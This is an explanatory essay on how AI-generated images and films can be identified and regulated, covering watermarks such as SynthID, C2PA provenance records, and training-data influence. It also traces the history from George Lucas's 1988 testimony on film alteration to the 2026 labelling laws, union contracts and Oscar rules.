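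To look for the mark, a program subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies every pixel by the matching +1 or −1, and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the brightness typically differs from its average by 50, what remains is usually within about

50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05

of zero. In a marked picture, each +1 or −1 also meets itself, and both (+1)² and (−1)² equal 1. The result is therefore close to 1, or 20 times the usual remainder. A program can set its threshold halfway between and almost never accuse an unmarked picture. This avoids most of the false alarms that trouble detectors.

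Google's SynthID uses a trained encoder to hide a watermark and a matching decoder to read it. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that the decoder should still find the watermark after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots the file. This describes Google's design goal, not a measured success rate. Researchers have removed other invisible watermarks in laboratory tests without visibly damaging the picture. Liang and colleagues recommend using watermarks alongside detectors and suggest extending their benchmark to test whether watermarks survive sharing.

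The signal is part of the picture, so a platform needs no special steps to preserve it, as long as its processing isn't too severe. But the company that runs the generator has to cooperate. Google (2026) acknowledged that the approach "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark" their own content. Nvidia, OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs have signed up, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that the checker would soon cover Apple's models. Of the seven generators in DF26, only Veo comes from any of these companies. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can decide whether to add a mark.

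Google opened its SynthID checker to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Google counts more than 180 billion marked items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), up from 20 billion when Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* introduced an earlier checker. These totals do not show what share of the AI-made pictures in circulation carries a mark.

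Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, points out that failing to find a mark does not prove that a person made the file. If 60 of the 100 fakes in the earlier example carried a readable mark, the detector would find those 60 with hardly any false alarms and miss the other 40. Google also bars bulk queries, so a video platform could not use the public page to screen everything its users upload.

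A positive watermark check shows that a participating company's AI made or edited the file, but not how much of the picture the AI changed, who used the tool, or which artists' work the model learned from. A watermark can usually show "where it came from" only by company or product name.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that gives a fuller account of how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Products usually label the records "Content Credentials".

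When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it calculates a hash, a fixed-length number that comes out completely different if even one pixel is different. It puts the hash in a short statement about how it took the picture and signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. If an artist brightens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry for the edit and a new hash. A viewer can then follow the entries back to the camera. If someone changes the file in a program that does not support the standard, the hash no longer matches.

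Keeping records of a file's origin and edits requires cooperation from the makers of cameras, AI generators and editing programs, and from the platforms that show the result. SecurityBrief US reported that Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach these records to pictures from its own camera app, and that video on three generations of Pixel phones would follow. Users can check whether a file is an unaltered camera original or, if not, which tools changed it. A photographer can therefore offer evidence that a picture is genuine, which neither a detector nor an AI watermark can supply.

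The signature protects the record well against secret changes but not against loss. Platforms commonly compress uploads into new files, which lose the record unless the platform deliberately carries it over. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reported that Instagram would support the labels "soon" and that Google's search engine and browser would begin to read them within months. Until most cameras, programs and platforms support these records, a missing one is no reason for suspicion, since nearly all older pictures lack one.

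A valid record shows only that the holder of a certain key signed a certain statement and that nobody has changed the file since. If an actor pretends to be wounded in front of a Pixel phone, the phone will still correctly sign the picture as a camera original. The viewer must also trust whoever controls the key, as a reader must trust a newspaper's caption.

SynthID and C2PA both rely mainly on someone choosing to attach information when the file is made. AI helps to hide and read SynthID's marks, but a C2PA check uses ordinary cryptography, not AI. For Lucas's remedy to work, both viewers and the companies that make the generators and cameras have to want it.

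### Which works did the model learn from?

"Where it came from" could also mean the films and pictures that a generated clip draws on. An effects artist who wants credit or payment would need to know which ones those were, but no watermark or camera record contains that information.

One way to look for a clip's sources is to compare it with everything in the training data and list the closest matches. This can expose a near copy, but it works less well when a model has combined the lighting of one film with the costumes of another. A close match also does not prove influence, since two artists may have drawn the same kind of dragon independently. The search requires the training data, which companies rarely release. The studios' experts in the Midjourney case can search it only because the court approved an agreement to hand it over.

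Another approach is to ask how the model would differ without a given work:

influence = error without the work − error with it

Here the error measures how badly a model accounts for the generated clip. If the error is 0.0103 when developers train the model without a certain film and 0.0100 when they include it, the film's influence is 0.0003. Testing 10 million works this way would mean training the model 10 million more times, so researchers estimate the change from the original model's internal values. An estimate of such a small difference can easily be wrong, especially for a very large network.

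Even an exact calculation of a training item's influence can mislead. Suppose the training data contains two nearly identical trailers for the same film. Removing either one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns from the other. Each trailer then scores close to zero, although the two together may have taught the model what the film's hero looks like. Developers can avoid this by removing everything connected with the film at once, but then somebody has to decide what belongs together, such as whether a fan's drawing of Darth Vader counts towards Lucasfilm's share, the fan's or both.

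Of the tasks Lucas's sentence could cover, AI is least able to trace a clip to the works that influenced it. Doing so requires cooperation from the company that trained the model, or a court order compelling it. The calculation needs no mark in the file, so it doesn't matter whether a platform preserves one. The result is a statistical estimate of influence, and a judge would still have to decide whether that influence amounted to unlawful copying.

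### "Made with AI" and "fake" in a film

Detectors and watermarks can at best show that a model produced or altered something. Whether it is fake depends on what someone claims about it. Real footage of an old flood becomes a fake when someone posts it as today's news, and an AI detector that works correctly won't flag it. A generated picture of a dragon is not a fake if its maker presents it as fantasy.

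Nearly every shot in *Attack of the Clones* contains visual effects, so most of what the audience sees never stood in front of a camera in that form. The curving corridor behind Samuel L. Jackson, which ILM's artists built on computers, is no more real than if an AI model had generated it. Even without effects, an actor plays a character on a set that carpenters built. Audiences accept this because feature films aren't presented as records of real events.

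A cinema audience would therefore learn very little from a detector's alarm. The detector could correctly flag Harrison Ford's younger face in *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*, although the filmmakers hid nothing that mattered and Ford had agreed to the process. A yes-or-no result would also put *The Brutalist*, which used AI to adjust its Hungarian dialogue, in the same category as a feature in which AI generated every image.

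A detailed provenance record suits films better because it can list what each tool did. But a film combines thousands of separate elements, and the studio would have to keep a record for each one through compositing, editing and colour correction. Signing only the finished file would confirm only that the film came from the company named in its opening titles.

Viewers often object to things that cannot be determined from the image alone. They may want to know whether an actor gave the performance, whether artists agreed to their work being used as training data, or whether a documentary invented its evidence. Software might recognise that a model changed an actor's face, but somebody would have to read the contract to find out whether the actor had consented.

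## Legal responsibility for altered and AI-made images

When Lucas told A Rabbit's Foot that people should face punishment for doing something illegal, he was relying on existing law. In 1988, he had instead asked Congress to change the law by giving artists rights that would have made some then legal business practices illegal.

### What Lucas asked for in 1988

On 3 March 1988 Lucas and Steven Spielberg appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on patents, copyrights and trademarks. The Los Angeles Times reported that the subcommittee was considering how to make American law comply with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Hollywood was then arguing over colorization, the use of computers to add colour to black-and-white films.

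Lucas told the senators that colorization was only the beginning. Engineers could already change a soundtrack or speed up a film. Soon, he said, they would be able to replace actors with "fresher faces", or alter the dialogue and change the actors' lip movements to match. A copyright owner could make a new "original" negative with any changes it wanted, and the old one could be lost. He said that people who altered works of art for profit or as an exercise of power were barbarians.

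/Film's *George Lucas Speaks Out Against Altering Films In 1988* reproduces the text of the speech from a fan site. The text seems reliable, because the Los Angeles Times quoted from the prepared statement the week of the speech, and a long sentence on artists' rights is the same in both.

Lucas's 1988 speech to Congress has proved very accurate as a forecast. ILM gave Harrison Ford a younger face 35 years later. But Ford agreed to the change, and Lucas had complained about owners who made changes without asking the artists. He asked Congress to limit what owners could do with the technology, not to stop the technology itself, and warned of the damage "if something is not done now". That request fits his present view that people should answer for what they do, but it is much harder to reconcile with his remark that "There's nothing you can do about it".

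### Colorization and moral rights

McNally's *Congressional Limits on Technological Alterations to Film* describes how films were colorized. Technicians copied the film to videotape and fed the signal into a computer, which divided each frame into a grid and gave every part a brightness and a color. An art director sorted the film into scenes, picked one key frame from each and chose the colors for everything in it. The computer applied those colors to the other frames, and the art director corrected any that shifted.

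Television companies also altered films in less obvious ways. They cropped widescreen pictures to fit a squarer screen, and ran some films 6 or 7 per cent faster, which takes seven or eight minutes off a two-hour film.

Turner Broadcasting, a major exhibitor of colorized films, pointed to its profits as proof that the public wanted them. Television programmers were less sure, because ratings sometimes fell back once the novelty wore off. Spielberg thought the figures were irrelevant. He wrote in his statement that the public could accept or reject a finished film but had no right to vote on how to make it.

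The legal dispute was over moral rights. Under the Berne Convention, authors have the right to be credited and to object to distortions of their work that would harm their honour or reputation, even after selling the copyright. France's highest court enforced moral rights in 1991, when it ruled for the heirs of the director John Huston, who had objected to a colorized version of *The Asphalt Jungle* on French television.

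In the United States, Huston had protested without success against the colorizing of *The Maltese Falcon*, a case Lucas mentioned to the senators. American copyright is mainly an economic right, and the studio usually owns it. A federal appeals court sided with the Monty Python group in 1976, after ABC had cut 27 per cent of a programme, but the comedians had kept the copyright in their scripts, and most Hollywood directors have no such claim.

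Giving film-makers moral rights would also have required deciding who a film's author is. Directors and screenwriters claimed authorship, but producers replied that they had brought the whole film together.

### The film-labelling law

The law that President Reagan signed on 31 October 1988 to join the Berne Convention neither expanded nor reduced authors' moral rights, according to Schwartz in *The National Film Preservation Act of 1988*. A separate bill, which failed, would have required the written consent of a film's "artistic authors" before anyone materially altered it.

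Because the directors' union expected to lose to the studios and publishers in the copyright committee, its allies in Congress attached a film amendment to a bill funding national parks and forests. They brought the actor James Stewart to the committee room to help. The version the House of Representatives passed in June 1988 listed "substitution of characters' bodies and faces" as an alteration, which is close to what Lucas had described in March. The final text mentioned only colorization and "other fundamental post-production changes", and exempted the customary practices of preparing a film for distribution or broadcast.

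The National Film Preservation Act created a National Film Registry of up to 25 films a year for three years, all at least ten years old. It did not forbid anyone to alter a film, but a colorized or materially altered copy of a registered film had to carry a label stating that it had been changed without the participation of its director, screenwriter and other creators.

Only the Attorney General could prosecute, usually after the Librarian of Congress had reported a case. Schwartz notes that the first remedy was to add the label. A pattern of wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $10,000. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes the Act as affirming film artists' right to have audiences notified. That description is generous, because artists could not go to court to enforce the right.

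The wording of the label was also a problem. McNally points out that an altered film had to carry it even if the director had taken part in the changes. Her example was *Lawrence of Arabia*. Its re-release restored the director's own unreleased edit but differed from the version first shown in cinemas, so the film would have had to carry a misleading label if it had been added to the registry.

A dispute over the meaning of "material alteration" ended the law. Some argued that adapting a film for television or videocassette always counted, and others that it hardly ever did. The rules took effect on 24 September 1990 for the first 25 films and on 7 February 1991 for the other 50, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Act Amendments and Reauthorization of the National Film Preservation Act* (1991). By then the Librarian wanted no role in labeling. He told Congress that a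 national library should preserve original films, so that people could judge alterations against them, and leave labels to the artists and the courts.

Congress repealed the Act on 26 June 1992, according to Justia's *1996 U.S. Code* (1996), and replaced it with a preservation law that did not require such labels. The rule had applied to the first 25 films for 21 months. A bill introduced the same year to label every materially altered film did not become law.

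This failed because the interested parties could not agree on which changes mattered, and Congress gave the decision to an institution that did not want it. It was easy to identify who was responsible, since the distributor's name was on the cassette, and anyone could see that *Casablanca* was in colour.

### The Special Editions

*Star Wars* was among the first 25 films on the National Film Registry, so its labelling rule for altered films applied to *Star Wars* until 1992. In 1997, Lucas released his Special Edition, which added computer-generated images and changed a scene so that the bounty hunter Greedo shoots at Han Solo first. If the rule had survived, the new version would probably have needed a label saying that the director had taken no part in the changes, even though Lucas made them himself.

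/Film accused Lucas of doing exactly what he had condemned, but partly excused him, arguing that he had spoken mainly about an author's rights and that *Star Wars* was his own work. Lucas makes the same defense. According to Festival de Cannes' *An encounter with George Lucas*, he said in 2024 that "a filmmaker should always have the right to do what he has imagined" and compared himself to Michelangelo.

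This answers only the part of the speech in which Lucas argued for authors. He also argued for the public, saying that American works of art belonged to the American people, that "our cultural history must not be allowed to be rewritten", and that people not yet born should be able to see his generation "as it saw itself". An author who replaces a famous film with a new version violates that principle just as a studio would. Asked about the original version of *Star Wars* in 2004, Lucas said, "The other movie, it's on VHS, if anybody wants it" (CFJC Today, *Original 1977 version of Star Wars will return to theatres*, 2025).

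The Library of Congress seems to have met the same attitude. In the fan forum thread *OFFICIAL*, Master Sifo-Dyas (2011) quoted a library employee as saying that the library had asked for *Star Wars* and Lucasfilm had offered the Special Edition. The library declined because that was not the film on the registry. The source is a fan's post, though it names the employee, Zoran Sinobad. If the post is accurate, Lucasfilm's offer was uncomfortably close to the new "original" that Lucas had warned about.

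The defence is also weaker for the later films. Lucas produced and co-wrote *Return of the Jedi*, but Richard Marquand, who died in 1987, directed it. Lucas changed the film in 1997 and again in 2011, when he gave Darth Vader new dialogue. In France, a director counts as one of a film's authors, so the defence is strong only for the film Lucas both wrote and directed.

Disney now owns every version of *Star Wars* and will bring the 1977 version back to cinemas on 19 February 2027, according to *Star Wars Returns to Theaters for 50th Anniversary* (2025). As the owner, it could alter them again. Unless Lucas kept a say over changes in the sale contract, American law gives him little more power to object than it gave Huston.

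### Who has to label AI-made pictures

Legislators have started to give separate duties to the companies that supply AI generators, the people who use them and the platforms that show the results. The table lists the main rules on labels, likenesses and abusive fakes, and its last column shows whether enforcing each one depends on somebody recognising AI-made content.

| Rule | In force from | Who must act | Does it depend on detection? |
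|---|---|---|---|
| EU: machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Companies that supply generators | No, an inspector can generate a picture and look for the mark |
| EU: disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Organisations and professionals who make them with AI | Usually |
| EU: ban on "nudifier" systems | 2 December 2026 | Suppliers and professional users | No, an inspector can test the system |
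| US: Take It Down Act | 19 May 2025 for crimes; 19 May 2026 for removal | People who post intimate images; platforms | Not for an image that the victim reports |
| California: AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Suppliers of large generators | No |
| California: laws on digital replicas | 1 January 2025 | Producers and others who use a replica | Seldom, if the production has a contract |
| China: labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Generators, platforms and users | Yes, when a label is missing |

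The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires AI-made and AI-altered images to carry a mark. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the mark must be readable by software and disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 gave suppliers of existing generators four extra months to comply, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Pictures already in circulation before 2 August need no mark, but the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

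A supplier that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the $10,000 in the American film law. The deadline for older generators passed only in December, so it is too early to tell how readily regulators will use these powers.

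The marking requirement works well against companies that want to do business in Europe, but much less well against a person who runs an open model at home and removes the mark. The separate duty to disclose deepfakes falls on whoever uses the AI, but the Act exempts private, non-professional use. Enforcing that duty requires someone to notice that a video is artificial and find out who made it, so a fine may come long after the video has done its damage.

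The Act also revives the old argument about "material alteration", because it exempts tools from marking if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Removing a safety wire presumably needs no mark and inventing an actor presumably does, but much of an effects studio's work lies in between. The authorities have more guidance this time, including guidelines the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and a voluntary code of practice on marking. The Act's requirements are also lighter for films. A deepfake in an evidently artistic or fictional work needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the viewer's enjoyment, and a line in the credits may be enough.

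California's AI Transparency Act resembles the EU's marking rule. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and requires their pictures, video and sound to carry a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system, the time and an identifying code. The company must also offer a free tool for reading the disclosure. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must show such records to their users from 1 January 2027. Makers of new cameras must offer to embed similar information from 2028.

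China's measures are broader because they also apply when somebody posts the file. The generator adds a visible label and a record inside the file, users must declare AI content when they upload it, and the platform checks. If the platform finds the record, it tells viewers that AI made the content. If it finds no record but the user has declared the content, it marks it as possibly AI-made. If it has neither but its software finds traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected AI content. That last step has all the weaknesses of detectors, so an honest film-maker's work may be wrongly marked.

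A Chinese company may supply a picture without the visible label if the customer asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. It must then keep a log of the transaction for at least six months. Chinese platforms also require users to register under their real names. These rules come closest of those in the table to Lucas's "you should be recognised", if he meant that the authorities should be able to find whoever made something. However, the police can use the same logs to find satirists as well as fraudsters.

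### Abusive fakes and borrowed faces

In the United States, the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of.

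One strength of the removal rule is that nobody has to prove how the image was made, so the platform only has to check the request. The platform is also easy to find, whereas the person who posted the image may be anonymous or abroad. Two days is quick compared with a court case, but slow when friends and colleagues can share a video within an hour. An altered copy isn't identical to the original, so the victim may have to find it and make a new request.

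The EU tries to stop these images from being made. Its new ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Suppliers may not sell such a system in the EU without adequate safeguards, and professional users may not use one for this purpose, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban can prevent harm, but only when European authorities can reach the supplier, and programs that people have already downloaded will keep working.

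Consent is the main issue when an ordinary film uses an actor's face. The EU's deepfake rule requires disclosure, so a film-maker could comply with it without asking the actor. Protection against use without consent has to come from privacy and image rights, much of which are in national law. Since 2021, China's Civil Code has prohibited infringing a person's image rights by using information technology to forge their likeness.

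California passed two laws on digital replicas of performers. One makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a producer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably clearly, and the performer had no lawyer or union in the negotiation. Under the other, anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead performer in a film without the heirs' consent can owe $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, although there are exceptions for uses such as documentary and satire.

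These laws deal with much of what Lucas feared in 1988. The producer can be identified and found, and the evidence is whether a signed document exists. Enforcement requires a detector only if the producer denies having used a replica. Having to pay $10,000 would hardly trouble a studio with a $200 million film, but a court order to stop showing the film would, if the family could get one before the opening weekend.

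### What the unions negotiated

Likeness laws protect particular people, so they offer little against an invented performer who resembles nobody. That gap was a large issue when SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, negotiated with the studios in 2026. The resulting agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Screen Daily reported that 91.4 per cent of votes were in favour.

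The agreement calls such figures "synthetic performers". In a memorandum, the producers say they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* counted these rules among the contract's big additions.

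The strength of the limits on AI performers in SAG-AFTRA's four-year deal depends on how the clause is read. RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve Four-Year Deal With AI Terms and Pension Merger* (2026) describes the clause as allowing AI performers only where they add value "to the motion picture". It also reports the union's argument that this condition, together with a provision for arbitration, will confine them to a handful of unusual cases. But the clause states what producers intend, which is weaker than a ban. An arbitrator may have to decide whether a lower budget counts as added value. The phrase "to the motion picture" suggests that it doesn't, since a saving benefits the studio and not the film, but a studio could reply that it spent the savings on a better ending.

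Under the more concrete terms on scanning, a producer needs an "articulable business reason" to scan an actor for a digital replica, and may not use the replica to replace the actor during a strike. The strike clause protects actors' main source of bargaining power, which is refusing to work, because a studio with a usable replica would have much less to fear from a strike.

The union knows which companies signed, and its members are on the set when the scanning happens, so it can object early without having to work backwards from the finished picture. But the contract binds only the producers who signed it, and a start-up that makes a feature with no actors has no reason to sign.

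The agreement that ended the Writers Guild's 2023 strike set rules for AI. Under it, a program cannot be a writer, and AI-generated text does not count as literary material, so a studio can't use a machine's draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A company must tell a writer if any material it gives them is AI-generated, and may not require anyone to use AI. The guild has since ratified a new agreement, which, like the actors', lasts four years instead of the usual three.

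The disclosure rule depends heavily on the company's honesty. A writer who suspects that an outline was made with AI cannot reliably prove it from the text alone, and would need emails, drafts or a colleague willing to talk.

### Credit and the Oscars

If Lucas meant credit when he said people should be "recognised", the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has some influence, because studios want its Oscars. In April 2025 it announced that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances. It said voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work, but largely left the judgement to them.

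The rules the Academy issued in 2026 for the following year's awards are firmer. A role can compete for an acting award only if it appears in the film's billing and a human demonstrably performed it, with consent. A screenplay must have a human author. The Academy can ask a production for more information about its use of AI and what humans contributed to the work.

Harrison Ford's performance in *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* would presumably pass this test, since he acted the scenes and agreed to the younger face, but an invented performer would fail it. The Academy can settle the matter before it gives the award, while most courts rule after the fact. It can also rely on contracts and production records instead of detection software. Its only real penalty is withholding an award, which won't deter a producer who never expected one.
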